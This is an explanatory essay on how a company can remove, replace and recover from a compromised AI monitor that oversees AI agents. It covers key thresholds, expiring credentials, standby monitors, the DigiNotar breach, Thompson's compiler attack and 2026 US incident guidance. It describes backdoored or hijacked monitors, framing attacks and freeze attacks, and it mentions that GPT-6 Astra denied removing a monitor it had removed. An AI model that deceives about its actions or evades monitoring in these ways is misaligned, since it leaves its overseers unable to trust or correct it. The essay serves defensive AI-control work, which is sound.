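To install a malicious monitor, a thief would need the keys for the targets, release and timestamp roles, or enough root keys to replace them all.

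Keyholders can withdraw a monitor by signing a new list without it. TUF rejects any list older than the last one a machine accepted, so an attacker can't bring the monitor back by resending the old list. But TUF controls only what a machine downloads, so the machines that obey the monitor must also check every few minutes that its version is still on the list, and ignore the monitor if it isn't.

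The company can also create separate removal keys that can take a version off the list but cannot add one. Someone who stole enough of these keys could disable the monitor but could not replace it.

Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles, and think one key each is usually enough for the other two. They also warn that a small organisation with too many keys is likely to store several together, where one theft would expose them all. Each key should be on a separate system with a different password. LWN explains in a report on Uptane, an update system for cars, that an attacker who takes over an update server also gets the private key that proves the server's identity if the key is stored there.

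Special hardware can protect a signing key from theft without preventing its misuse. In 2008 an attacker broke into a system that Red Hat, a maker of the Linux operating system, used to sign its software. Red Hat believed that the key was safe because extracting it required physical access to custom hardware. But the attacker could still use the system to sign malicious versions of a widely used program, and Red Hat had no secure way to withdraw users' trust in them.

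Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to stealing the key. A keyholder who signs whatever an agent submits has in effect given the agent the key. Keyholders should read each request on a device that no agent can control, and compare its hash with one they received separately.

### Replacing stolen keys

If a thief steals two of five root keys and the threshold is three, the other three keyholders can sign a new root list that cancels the stolen keys and names replacements. The company can also cancel and replace stolen targets keys, and can change those keys regularly in case a theft goes undetected.

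If the thief steals three root keys, this method no longer works. The rightful holders may still have copies of the keys and sign a new list, but the thief can sign a rival one, and the machines can't tell which is legitimate. Samuel and colleagues conclude that recovery then requires some other trusted way to reach the machines.

Fedora, another version of Linux, lacked one in 2008 when an attacker broke into its signing server. Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old key, which the attacker might have had. A company can avoid this problem by having engineers check the hash of a new root list with the keyholders in person, then visit each machine to install the list by hand. This is slow, but necessary only if a thief has stolen three keys.

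A threshold that is too high creates the opposite problem. Samuel and colleagues suggest that even a small project could have two keys and require both. That protects against the theft of one key, but if either keyholder loses theirs, nobody can sign a replacement.

### Authority that expires

A removal order has no effect if it never reaches the machines. Samuel and colleagues describe a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps sending a machine old information so that it never detects a newer version. A compromised monitor that controls a machine's network connection could hide the order to remove it in the same way. TUF limits such attacks by putting an expiry date on every signed file.

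The company can also make the monitor's authority expire. Suppose the monitor's credentials last seven days, and three of five keyholders must sign each renewal. If the keyholders stop signing, the monitor's authority ends within seven days, or after three and a half on average, without anyone having to prove it is compromised. Two dishonest keyholders can neither renew the credentials by themselves nor stop the other three from renewing them.

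The machines that obey the monitor have to enforce the expiry date, since a compromised monitor would ignore it. They also need a clock that the monitor can't change. Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter a machine's clock may be able to hide that a file has expired.

With this arrangement, a good monitor can lose its authority because too many keyholders miss a renewal. If each keyholder has a 5% chance of missing a renewal, independently of the others, the chance that at least three miss it is about 0.12%. Over 52 weekly renewals, the chance of at least one lapse is about 6%. Opening each renewal a few days early would lower this risk, because someone could remind the keyholders who haven't signed.

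Renewing the credentials automatically would prevent lapses, but it would also keep a compromised monitor in service indefinitely. Weekly signing works much like automatic renewal if keyholders sign out of habit. Carlucci and colleagues warn that ordinary variations in working practice can gradually weaken safeguards without any single failure. Each renewal request should therefore give keyholders something to check, such as the latest audit results and the share of the agents' work that reached the monitor.

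A monitor's powers can expire after different lengths of time. Its power to block individual actions might last seven days. Its power to halt every machine could be issued only when needed and last an hour, because seven days is far too long to wait for a compromised monitor to lose that power.

### Replacing the monitor on a schedule

The company can also replace the monitor at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a compromise. Suppose it does this every 90 days, a compromise is equally likely to begin on any day, and every replacement is clean. A compromise that begins on day 10 then lasts 80 days, and the average compromise lasts 45. If discovering the compromise and removing the protected monitor would otherwise have taken 90 days, the schedule halves the company's average exposure.

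A 30-day cycle would reduce the average to 15 days, but a replacement can itself be compromised. Suppose the monitor has a 2% yearly chance of becoming compromised in service, and each replacement has a separate 0.2% chance of being compromised when it arrives.

| Replacement cycle | Yearly exposure from compromises in service | Yearly exposure from bad replacements | Yearly chance of receiving a bad replacement |
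|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.9 days | 0.7 days | 0.8% |
| 30 days | 0.3 days | 0.7 days | 2.4% |

Bad replacements cause the same exposure under both cycles, because a shorter cycle brings in more of them but keeps each for less time. Shortening the cycle therefore helps against slow harm, such as code theft, but it increases the risk if the monitor can do its greatest harm within minutes of installation, because the yearly chance of receiving a bad one triples. The company should test each replacement and withhold the monitor's most dangerous powers for the first few weeks.

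### Proactive recovery and spare replicas

Software can make some replacements automatically within minutes. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a service that runs on several replicas, machines that hold the same data and carry out the same requests. The service can survive any number of faults over its lifetime if fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within a short period called the window of vulnerability.

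The replicas recover on a timer because a compromised one may appear to work normally. An attacker can't stop the timer without physical access to the machine. When the timer goes off, a small program in read-only memory takes control, saves the replica's data and restarts the machine with clean code from write-protected storage. The replica then changes the keys it shares with other machines, so an attacker who has copied the old ones can't impersonate it. It also compares its data with the other replicas' and replaces anything corrupt.

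Castro and Liskov tested the method on a file service with four replicas. In the smaller test, recovery took at most 43 seconds, which gave a window of vulnerability of about 4 minutes, and the recoveries slowed the service by 16%. In the larger test, recovery took at most 144 seconds, the window was about 10.5 minutes, and the slowdown was 2%. Castro and Liskov simulated the restarts and the special hardware in software, so these figures are estimates of how a real installation would perform.

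Castro and Liskov's later journal article, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, lists software bugs and operator mistakes as causes of faults alongside attacks. Timed recovery works without engineers having to identify the cause or the faulty replica. Castro and Liskov note that some earlier systems expelled suspected replicas and could become unsafe if they expelled a working one.

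A replica can't work while it restarts, so replicas have to take turns restarting. With four replicas, one can restart without interrupting the service. But if another is compromised and doesn't respond, only two are left, and agreement needs three, so the service has to wait.

The company can avoid the wait by running extra monitors. If the monitors send their verdicts to a single counter, the company needs one spare for each monitor that may be restarting. With up to *f* monitors compromised and up to *k* restarting, it needs 2*f* + *k* + 1 monitors in total. For example, it needs four if one may be compromised and one may be restarting.

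If several servers must agree on the outcome, any two groups large enough to decide must share an honest monitor, even with *k* monitors missing from each group. The company then needs at least 3*f* + 2*k* + 1 monitors, which is six when *f* and *k* are both 1.

### Reinstalling poisoned weights

Read-only storage ensures that each recovery restores exactly the file that engineers approved. If that file contains a backdoor, so does every restored copy, and a company cannot remove the backdoor by reinstalling the monitor more often.

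The 45-day average therefore applies only to compromises that the replacement does not share. In the earlier breakdown of the 2% yearly risk, stolen keys accounted for 0.8 percentage points and a hijacked update channel for 0.5. A clean reinstallation with new keys would end these compromises, but not those caused by poisoned training data and a flawed base model, which accounted for the other 0.7 points.

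Castro and Liskov acknowledge a similar limit. Their method does not help much if replicas tend to fail together, so they suggest using different operating systems, separately written programs and different administrators. For an AI monitor, the equivalent is to alternate between monitors built on different base models and training data. If one of two alternating monitors has a backdoor, the attacker can use it for only about half the year. This reduces the exposure but does not remove the backdoor, and it may not deter an attacker who can wait 90 days.

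### Cutting the monitor off by hand

Votes and expiry dates work only if a machine enforces them. If the attacker controls that machine, somebody has to cut the monitor's power or network connection by hand. A company that rents its machines from a cloud provider can instead keep a separate account with permission to isolate them. The password for this account should stay offline, where neither the monitor nor the agents can reach it.

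The cut-off has to cover every copy of the monitor, and engineers must stop the failover system from starting another. Perez warns that stopping an agentic system at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

The company can give everyone in the server room access to the switch without letting any single insider remove the monitor, if using the switch only suspends the monitor and also halts the agents. The suspension lasts until three keyholders either confirm the removal or restore the monitor. An insider who uses the switch without good reason can interrupt work, but can't get the agents to act unmonitored.

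An insider could still use the emergency switch every day. Castro and Liskov faced a similar problem with replicas that might repeatedly request recovery, so they had the other replicas reject a repeated request if it came too soon. A company can't safely ignore any use of an emergency switch, but it can record who uses it and withdraw that person's access after a false alarm they can't explain.

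### What the agents do in the meantime

Halting all the agents is the safest response to losing the monitor, provided that they can stop safely. Perez points out that an abrupt shutdown at a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut down in a set order. The EU AI Act likewise requires high-risk systems to have a stop procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". An agent that halts while moving a customer database could leave half the records in each place. The company should decide beforehand which tasks can stop at once and which ones a simple program with fixed rules must finish or undo.

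Companies that can't halt work for long can keep a standby monitor to take over when the main one is out of service, and let the agents continue with reduced powers. In the invented company, the agents might still write and test code in an isolated environment, but not release software, delete data or connect to the internet.

The standby may be a weaker model, so the limits on the agents matter. Suppose the main monitor misses 4% of dangerous changes and the standby misses 10%. If the agents attempt only a fifth as many dangerous changes as usual while the standby runs, 2% of the usual total will get through (0.2 × 10%), half as many as with the main monitor. If the agents kept their full powers, two and a half times as many would get through, and an attacker would have a reason to force the switch to the standby.

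The standby monitor should use a different base model and different keys from the main monitor, so that a single flaw or stolen key doesn't compromise both. It should also judge a sample of real work every day, without the power to act on its verdicts, so that engineers know it works before they need it. An attacker who has compromised the standby would benefit from the main monitor's removal, which is another reason to limit what the agents can do while the standby is in charge.

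### Rehearsing the removal

A removal path can stop working without anyone noticing, for example when a keyholder leaves the company or a new release system starts taking its passwords from the monitor. If the company rehearses the removal once a year, such a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average. Quarterly rehearsals cut that to about six weeks.

A rehearsal should test both the legal authority and the technical capacity to remove the monitor, by having the keyholders actually vote and the engineers actually cut it off. Perez's study of about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm suggests that either can be missing. Based on classifications by two language models, nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly technical capacity in cases involving agentic systems,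 and mostly legal authority in cases of misinformation and economic harm.

During each rehearsal, the team should measure how long each step takes. It should also confirm that the agents halted or lost the intended powers, that every machine refused the old monitor's credentials, and that no spare copy started. In Castro and Liskov's design, the other replicas can time a recovery and alert an administrator if it takes too long, because an attacker may be delaying it. The team should likewise investigate a rehearsal that suddenly takes twice as long as the last one.

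Scheduled replacements test the installation and the standby but not a disputed vote or the physical cut-off, so the company should rehearse those two separately, sometimes without notice and at a weekend.

### How an attacker could use the removal path

Every way to remove a monitor is also available to an attacker, but leaving out a planned removal path does not solve this problem. Whoever owns the machines can still unplug them, and an unplanned path may depend on one administrator whom nobody checks.

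The risk from a planned removal path can be small. Suppose each of five keys has a 1% yearly chance of theft, and a tenth of that risk comes from causes that expose all five at once. The chance that a thief gets at least three is then about 0.1% a year. If a hostile removal leaves the agents unmonitored for 5 days, the path adds an average of 0.005 unmonitored days a year. Suppose the path also shortens the removal of a known compromised monitor from 60 days to 7, and the monitor has a 2% yearly chance of compromise. The path then avoids an average of 0.02 × 53, or 1.06, days a year under a compromised monitor. It is worthwhile unless an unmonitored day is more than about 200 times as bad as a day under the compromised monitor.

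That average understates the danger, because an attacker would choose when to remove the monitor. Five unmonitored days could be disastrous if the attacker had already prepared an agent to steal customer data. Removing the monitor should therefore halt the agents or cut their powers, so that an attacker who uses the path can interrupt the company's work but can't leave the agents free to act unwatched.

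Someone who wants to extort money or harm a competitor can still benefit from an interruption. An interruption can also be dangerous if AI agents help run a hospital or a power grid. Operators of such systems need a standby that can keep essential work going, and they should test it as thoroughly as the main monitor.

An attacker may not need to steal any keys if they can persuade honest keyholders to remove an uncompromised monitor. A convincing forged log and a claim that the company has only minutes to act might be enough. Suspending the monitor before deciding whether to remove it makes this deception harder. With the agents halted or restricted, the keyholders can take a few hours to check the evidence against the original records, and the company loses only the work the agents would otherwise have done in that time.

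## Replacing a monitor that is suspected or known to be compromised

Keyholders who have suspended a monitor must still decide whether to replace it, often before anyone can prove that it is compromised.

### Deciding on weak evidence

Suppose the invented company thinks there is a 2% chance that its monitor is compromised, and then a scan flags it. The scan catches 60% of compromised monitors and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 such monitors, 200 would be compromised, and the scan would flag 120 of them. It would also flag 490 of the 9,800 good ones. Only 120 of the 610 flagged monitors would be compromised, so the flag raises the chance from 2% to about 20%.

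Let *p* be the chance that the monitor is compromised and *L* the harm that replacing it now would prevent. Keeping it then has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Replacing it costs *C*, whether or not it was compromised. The company should therefore replace the monitor when

*p* × *L* > *C*

If replacement costs $200,000 and would prevent $2 million of harm, it is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 10%. Before the alarm, the expected loss was $40,000, so the company was right to keep the monitor. After the alarm it is about $400,000, so the company should replace it. Harm the monitor has already done does not count, because replacement cannot undo it.

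The rule assumes that the replacement is clean. If half of the 20% risk comes from a possible flaw in a base model that the replacement shares, replacing the monitor removes only the other half. The expected saving then falls to about $200,000, which barely covers the cost.

Investigating first may be cheaper. Suppose the company can suspend the monitor for a week and spend $50,000 on an investigation that detects 90% of compromises and has no false positives. The expected costs are $50,000 for the investigation, $36,000 for replacing the monitor if it is found to be compromised, and $40,000 for a compromise the investigation misses. They total $126,000, less than the $200,000 for immediate replacement. But if the suspension halted work worth $50,000 a day, the week would cost more than a new monitor.

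An alarm is also less likely to indicate a real compromise if the company scans often. If it scans every month and considers only compromises that began since the last clean scan, the chance of compromise before each scan is about 0.17%. The same alarm raises that chance to only about 2%, which is too low to justify replacement.

### Framing an honest monitor

An adversary who knows the rule can try to cause a false alarm. The company measured its 5% false-alarm rate when nobody was trying to do this. If there is a 10% chance that an honest monitor is being framed by someone who can always set off the scan, the false-alarm rate rises to 14.5%. The chance of compromise after an alarm is then only about 8%, which is below the 10% threshold, but a company that still uses the 5% rate would replace the monitor.

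Each time an adversary gets a good monitor replaced, it costs the company $200,000 and leaves it relying for a while on a standby that may be weaker. The adversary gains much more if they have already tampered with the likely replacement. Keyholders who have replaced three good monitors may also ignore the fourth alarm, even if it is genuine.

The adversary can make a fooled monitor look compromised. For example, it might hide a persuasive note in a code change, wait for the monitor to approve the change, and report the note as a backdoor trigger. Engineers could reproduce the effect, and the company had agreed to accept that kind of evidence. Before acting on it, they should give the same note to models from other families. If the note fools those models too, it is probably ordinary manipulation. If it fools only the suspected monitor, a backdoor is more likely, though that monitor may just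 be easier to persuade.

A second alarm from an independent test with the same error rates would raise the chance of compromise from 20% to about 75%. But if both tests read the same log, one forged entry could set off both. The company should prepare several replacements and pick one at random after the accusation, so an adversary can't be sure which one to tamper with.

### DigiNotar and the cost of dependence

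Replacing a monitor can require far more than buying a new one if other systems have come to depend on the old one. The Dutch company DigiNotar issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Browsers around the world accepted its certificates, and Dutch public services used them for tasks such as citizen log-ins and vehicle registration.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012), a report for the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs a break-in at DigiNotar. An intruder entered the company's outer web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the network that held its certificate servers on 1 July. The first false certificate dates from 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after staff restored a routine test that had stopped working. The test revealed certificates that were missing from the company's records. Staff cancelled the false certificates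 they found that day and more on 21 and 27 July. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the attack.

They had missed a certificate for Google's websites. In August an attacker used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. On 28 August a customer of an Iranian internet provider reported a browser warning, and DigiNotar cancelled the certificate the next day, 41 days after discovering the break-in. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities about the attack.

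Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had broken into all eight certificate servers. Most of the logs were on those servers, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. Software might also have been unable to tell a false certificate from a genuine one. Since nobody could reliably separate the good certificates from the bad, the technical standards required withdrawing every certificate from the affected systems.

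On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the service browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid. The service had rejected only certificates known to be false, and it began rejecting any certificate missing from the company's records. Two days later, the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and had its own director appointed to run the company. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) presented Fox-IT's interim findings on 5 September. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

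Removing DigiNotar's certificates took longer. According to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011), the newspaper NRC reported that most Dutch government websites came close to a blackout. CIO reports that the Dutch minister Donner warned that immediate withdrawal could block automated traffic between computers, so the government replaced the certificates in phases. In *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*, Forstrom (2011) announced that, at the Dutch government's explicit request, Microsoft would delay its update rejecting all DigiNotar certificates by a week in the Netherlands. Dutch users could still install the update manually.

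DigiNotar's government certificates stayed valid until 28 September, 25 days after the government withdrew its trust. Most of the other public certificates ended on 1 November, except those for the Dutch tax and customs administration, which took extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk. Fox-IT never examined two systems because the tax and customs administration couldn't do without them.

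Dependence on DigiNotar made it as hard to remove as a rule against removal could have, though nobody had designed it to be irremovable. The Netherlands, which relied on it most, was the last country to receive Microsoft's update automatically, because the Dutch government had asked for a delay. The delay was defensible, since the known attack had targeted people in Iran and blocking government traffic would have done immediate harm. The government would have had less reason to ask for a delay if it had already had certificates from a second issuer.

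The replacement cost, *C*, rises as more systems depend on the monitor. If so many systems rely on the invented company's monitor that replacing it costs $1.5 million instead of $200,000, the replacement threshold rises from 10% to 75%. Two independent alarms would raise the probability of compromise only to about that threshold. Before connecting another system to the monitor, the company should estimate how much the connection adds to *C* and set up another way for that system to get its approvals.

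### The order of recovery

Timing matters once the company decides to act, because delays can make otherwise valid interventions ineffective, as Carlucci and colleagues warn. The steps below apply to both suspected and proven compromises, although the company can stop the replacement and restore the monitor if the evidence shows it was not compromised.

| Step | If the company skips it | If the company does it late |
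|---|---|---|
| 1. Withdraw the monitor's powers | The monitor can halt machines or block its own replacement | Whoever controls it learns of the suspicion and acts first |
| 2. Start the standby | Agents work unmonitored, or all work stops | Managers press to switch the suspect back on |
| 3. Copy the evidence out of its reach | Nobody can tell how the compromise began, so the rebuild may repeat it | An attacker has time to alter the records |
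| 4. Revoke its keys | The attacker returns with old credentials | The attacker uses them to create new ones |
| 5. Re-examine what it approved | Malicious code stays in use | More software comes to rely on that code |
| 6. Rebuild the monitor | The company depends on the standby and has no spare | Pressure grows to lift the limits on the agents |
| 7. Restore the protection | Agents can disable the new monitor | They have longer to try |

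Engineers must remove the monitor's powers before they question it or test suspected triggers on the live system. Either step could alert whoever controls the monitor, as could discussing the plan on channels it reads. Its answers would also prove little, since GPT-6 Astra denied removing a monitor that it had removed. Engineers should plan in person, then make every machine that accepts the monitor's commands reject them, starting with the command to halt everything.

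Cutting off one server may not be enough to contain a compromised monitor. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, noted that a compromised agent may have access to many tools and services. A monitor with credentials across a company poses the same problem. The agents it monitors should stay halted until the standby monitor is running.

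Engineers should disconnect the suspect machine from the network and, before switching it off, copy its memory, which may hold traces found nowhere else. They also need the model's weights, its settings and the inputs that raised suspicion. They shouldn't count on reproducing the incident later because, as ExecutiveGov notes, AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security executive, recommends using logs made by the systems an agent acts on and treating the agent's own account as only a claim. DigiNotar had few such logs. Suspicious entries in the logs it did have could still be clues, but their absence didn't prove that nothing was wrong.

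The credentials to revoke include the monitor's own and any passwords it could have read in the agents' code. DigiNotar first revoked the false certificates it knew about and missed the most important one. Engineers can avoid this problem by accepting only credentials on a new list of valid ones, provided they draw up the list from records the attacker could not edit. They normally copy the evidence before revoking credentials, because replacing credentials can overwrite traces of the attack. If someone is using a stolen key, engineers should revoke it immediately, even if that destroys some evidence.

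The company should review past approvals back to the last date for which it has good evidence that the monitor was clean. If ten malicious changes have gone through since then and the review has a 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For its most important systems, the company should therefore restore versions from before that date and add later changes back only after a person has checked them. Reviewers should start with changes to build tools, agents' permissions and the monitor's own code, because the rebuild depends on them. They should also check what the monitor blocked.

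How to rebuild the monitor depends on how the attacker got in, as the earlier table of cures shows. Afterwards, engineers can replay the incident to see whether the new monitor would have caught it.

The company should restore the protection in two stages. The lock that stops agents from editing the monitor has to be in place as soon as the new monitor goes into service. The slower rules that also apply to people should take effect only after the new monitor has completed a trial, as with the first monitor.

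### Rebuilding with tools that may be tainted

The attacker may also have tampered with the tools that engineers use for the rebuild, especially if the compromised monitor approved updates to them. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed how serious this can be in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He targeted a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into a file that a computer can run.

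Thompson first changed a compiler's source code so that the compiler would add a secret way in whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He then added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling this version, he could delete both changes from the source code. Inspecting the source would then reveal nothing wrong, but compiling it with the malicious compiler would produce another malicious compiler.

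*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) recounts that Thompson successfully used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson had also altered a tool for inspecting executable files so that it would hide the change. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the danger ten years earlier, after examining the Multics operating system for the US Air Force.

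Diverse double-compiling, an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998, can detect the attack. It requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second, different compiler:

1. Compile the source code with the suspect compiler and check that the result is identical to the suspect's own executable file. This confirms that the compiler can reproduce itself, which a malicious one can do too.
2. Compile the same source code with the second compiler. The resulting file will usually differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
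3. Use the compiler produced in step 2 to compile the source code again.
4. Compare the result of step 3 with the suspect's executable file, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it and the compiler from step 2 are translations of the same source code, so they should produce identical files when they compile that code. If the suspect contained Thompson's additions, the files would differ, because the additions are not in the source code and would be missing from the result of step 3.

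The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as its flaws do not affect this result. An attacker who planted matching additions in both compilers could defeat the test. The compiler being tested must also always produce the same file from the same source code, or it could fail even if it is uncompromised. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved the method formally and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and a small compiler with deliberate malicious changes.

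A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source code for malicious instructions. The invented company can use the method to check the compiler that builds the conventional parts of its monitoring system, such as the vote counter and the signature verifier.

### Why the method does not carry over to trained models

For an AI monitor, the nearest equivalent to Wheeler's test would be to repeat the training on trusted machines and compare the resulting weights. But the weights may differ even if nobody tampered with the training. Large training runs divide the arithmetic among many processors, which may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding can make the total depend on the order. With rounding to three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 is 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives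 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Such differences can accumulate over a long training run.

Engineers can force a fixed order, though this is usually slower. A match would then show that the weights came from the stated data and procedure, so the check would expose a supplier who had edited them afterwards. It would not expose poisoned data, because honest training on poisoned examples reproduces the backdoor. Nobody can read millions of training examples and work out their effect, the way a programmer can with a compiler's source code.

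A second base model can't replace the second compiler either, because two good monitors can disagree about whether a code change is safe, while two correct compilers must preserve the meaning of the same program. Comparing the monitors' verdicts helps engineers choose cases to examine, but a disagreement doesn't prove that either monitor has a backdoor.

Thompson's attack has a closer parallel in training data. If the old monitor labels its successor's training examples, the successor can inherit the old monitor's blind spots even if it started from a clean base model. Engineers should exclude those labels and any from models that learned from the old monitor. They can have people and a model from another family label a fresh set.

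Retraining can also hide a problem. If engineers train the monitor to reject a known trigger, it may learn to reject only that string and pass tests that use it while still being compromised. Engineers should keep some variations of the trigger out of the training data and test the monitor on those.

### What the October 2026 practices cover

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, covers part of this problem. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

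The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. To prepare, organisations should limit what agents can access, rehearse incidents and build ways to stop agents quickly. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later stages. After an incident, organisations should preserve the evidence, including model weights and the actions that controls rejected. They should revoke any credentials the agents accessed, and have people verify the key facts with help from models outside the family under investigation. They should recover from verified copies and keep agents from resuming work until the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms have passed their checks. They should also tell affected parties and make any reports the law requires.

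Recommended practices for monitors include attacking them to find weaknesses, keeping agents away from monitoring processes and logs, and treating anything a monitor reads as a possible attack on it. Organisations should also have shutdown policies for monitor outages or tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These measures help when a monitor is fooled or disabled, but National Law Review's summary lists no separate procedure for one that has become hostile.

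The definition of an incident also leaves out some compromised monitors. An "SI control incident" requires an agent to take significant "uninstructed" actions that breach the operator's controls. Actions directed by an adversary count as instructed, and a footnote applies this to models with deliberate backdoors. A monitor that approves malicious code in response to an attacker's trigger therefore falls outside the definition. A monitor with misaligned goals that blocks its own replacement could fall within it if the monitor can act autonomously and so counts as an agent, but a monitor that only returns verdicts might not.

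The executive writing in TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion of backdoored models a blind spot. He also objects that organisations following the guidance would monitor the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network, but not the identities and access tokens agents use to act. That omission matters for a monitor whose main power comes from a credential that can halt every machine.

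The agencies drew the boundary because they distinguish incidents that an AI system causes from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system is the target, though they recognise that one event can be both. Planting a backdoor in a monitor compromises the integrity of a computer system, so it is already a cybersecurity incident under US law. NIST's existing response guidance, SP 800-61, applies, although NIST wrote it for conventional systems.

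NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) lists revising SP 800-61 as an area for future work. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The first part would naturally cover a backdoored monitor, and the second a monitor with misaligned goals.

On the first day of an incident, engineers may not know whether the cause is a backdoor, a misaligned goal or a stolen key. The company's plan should therefore start by withdrawing the monitor's powers in every case, and leave classifying the cause until someone has to decide which reports to file.
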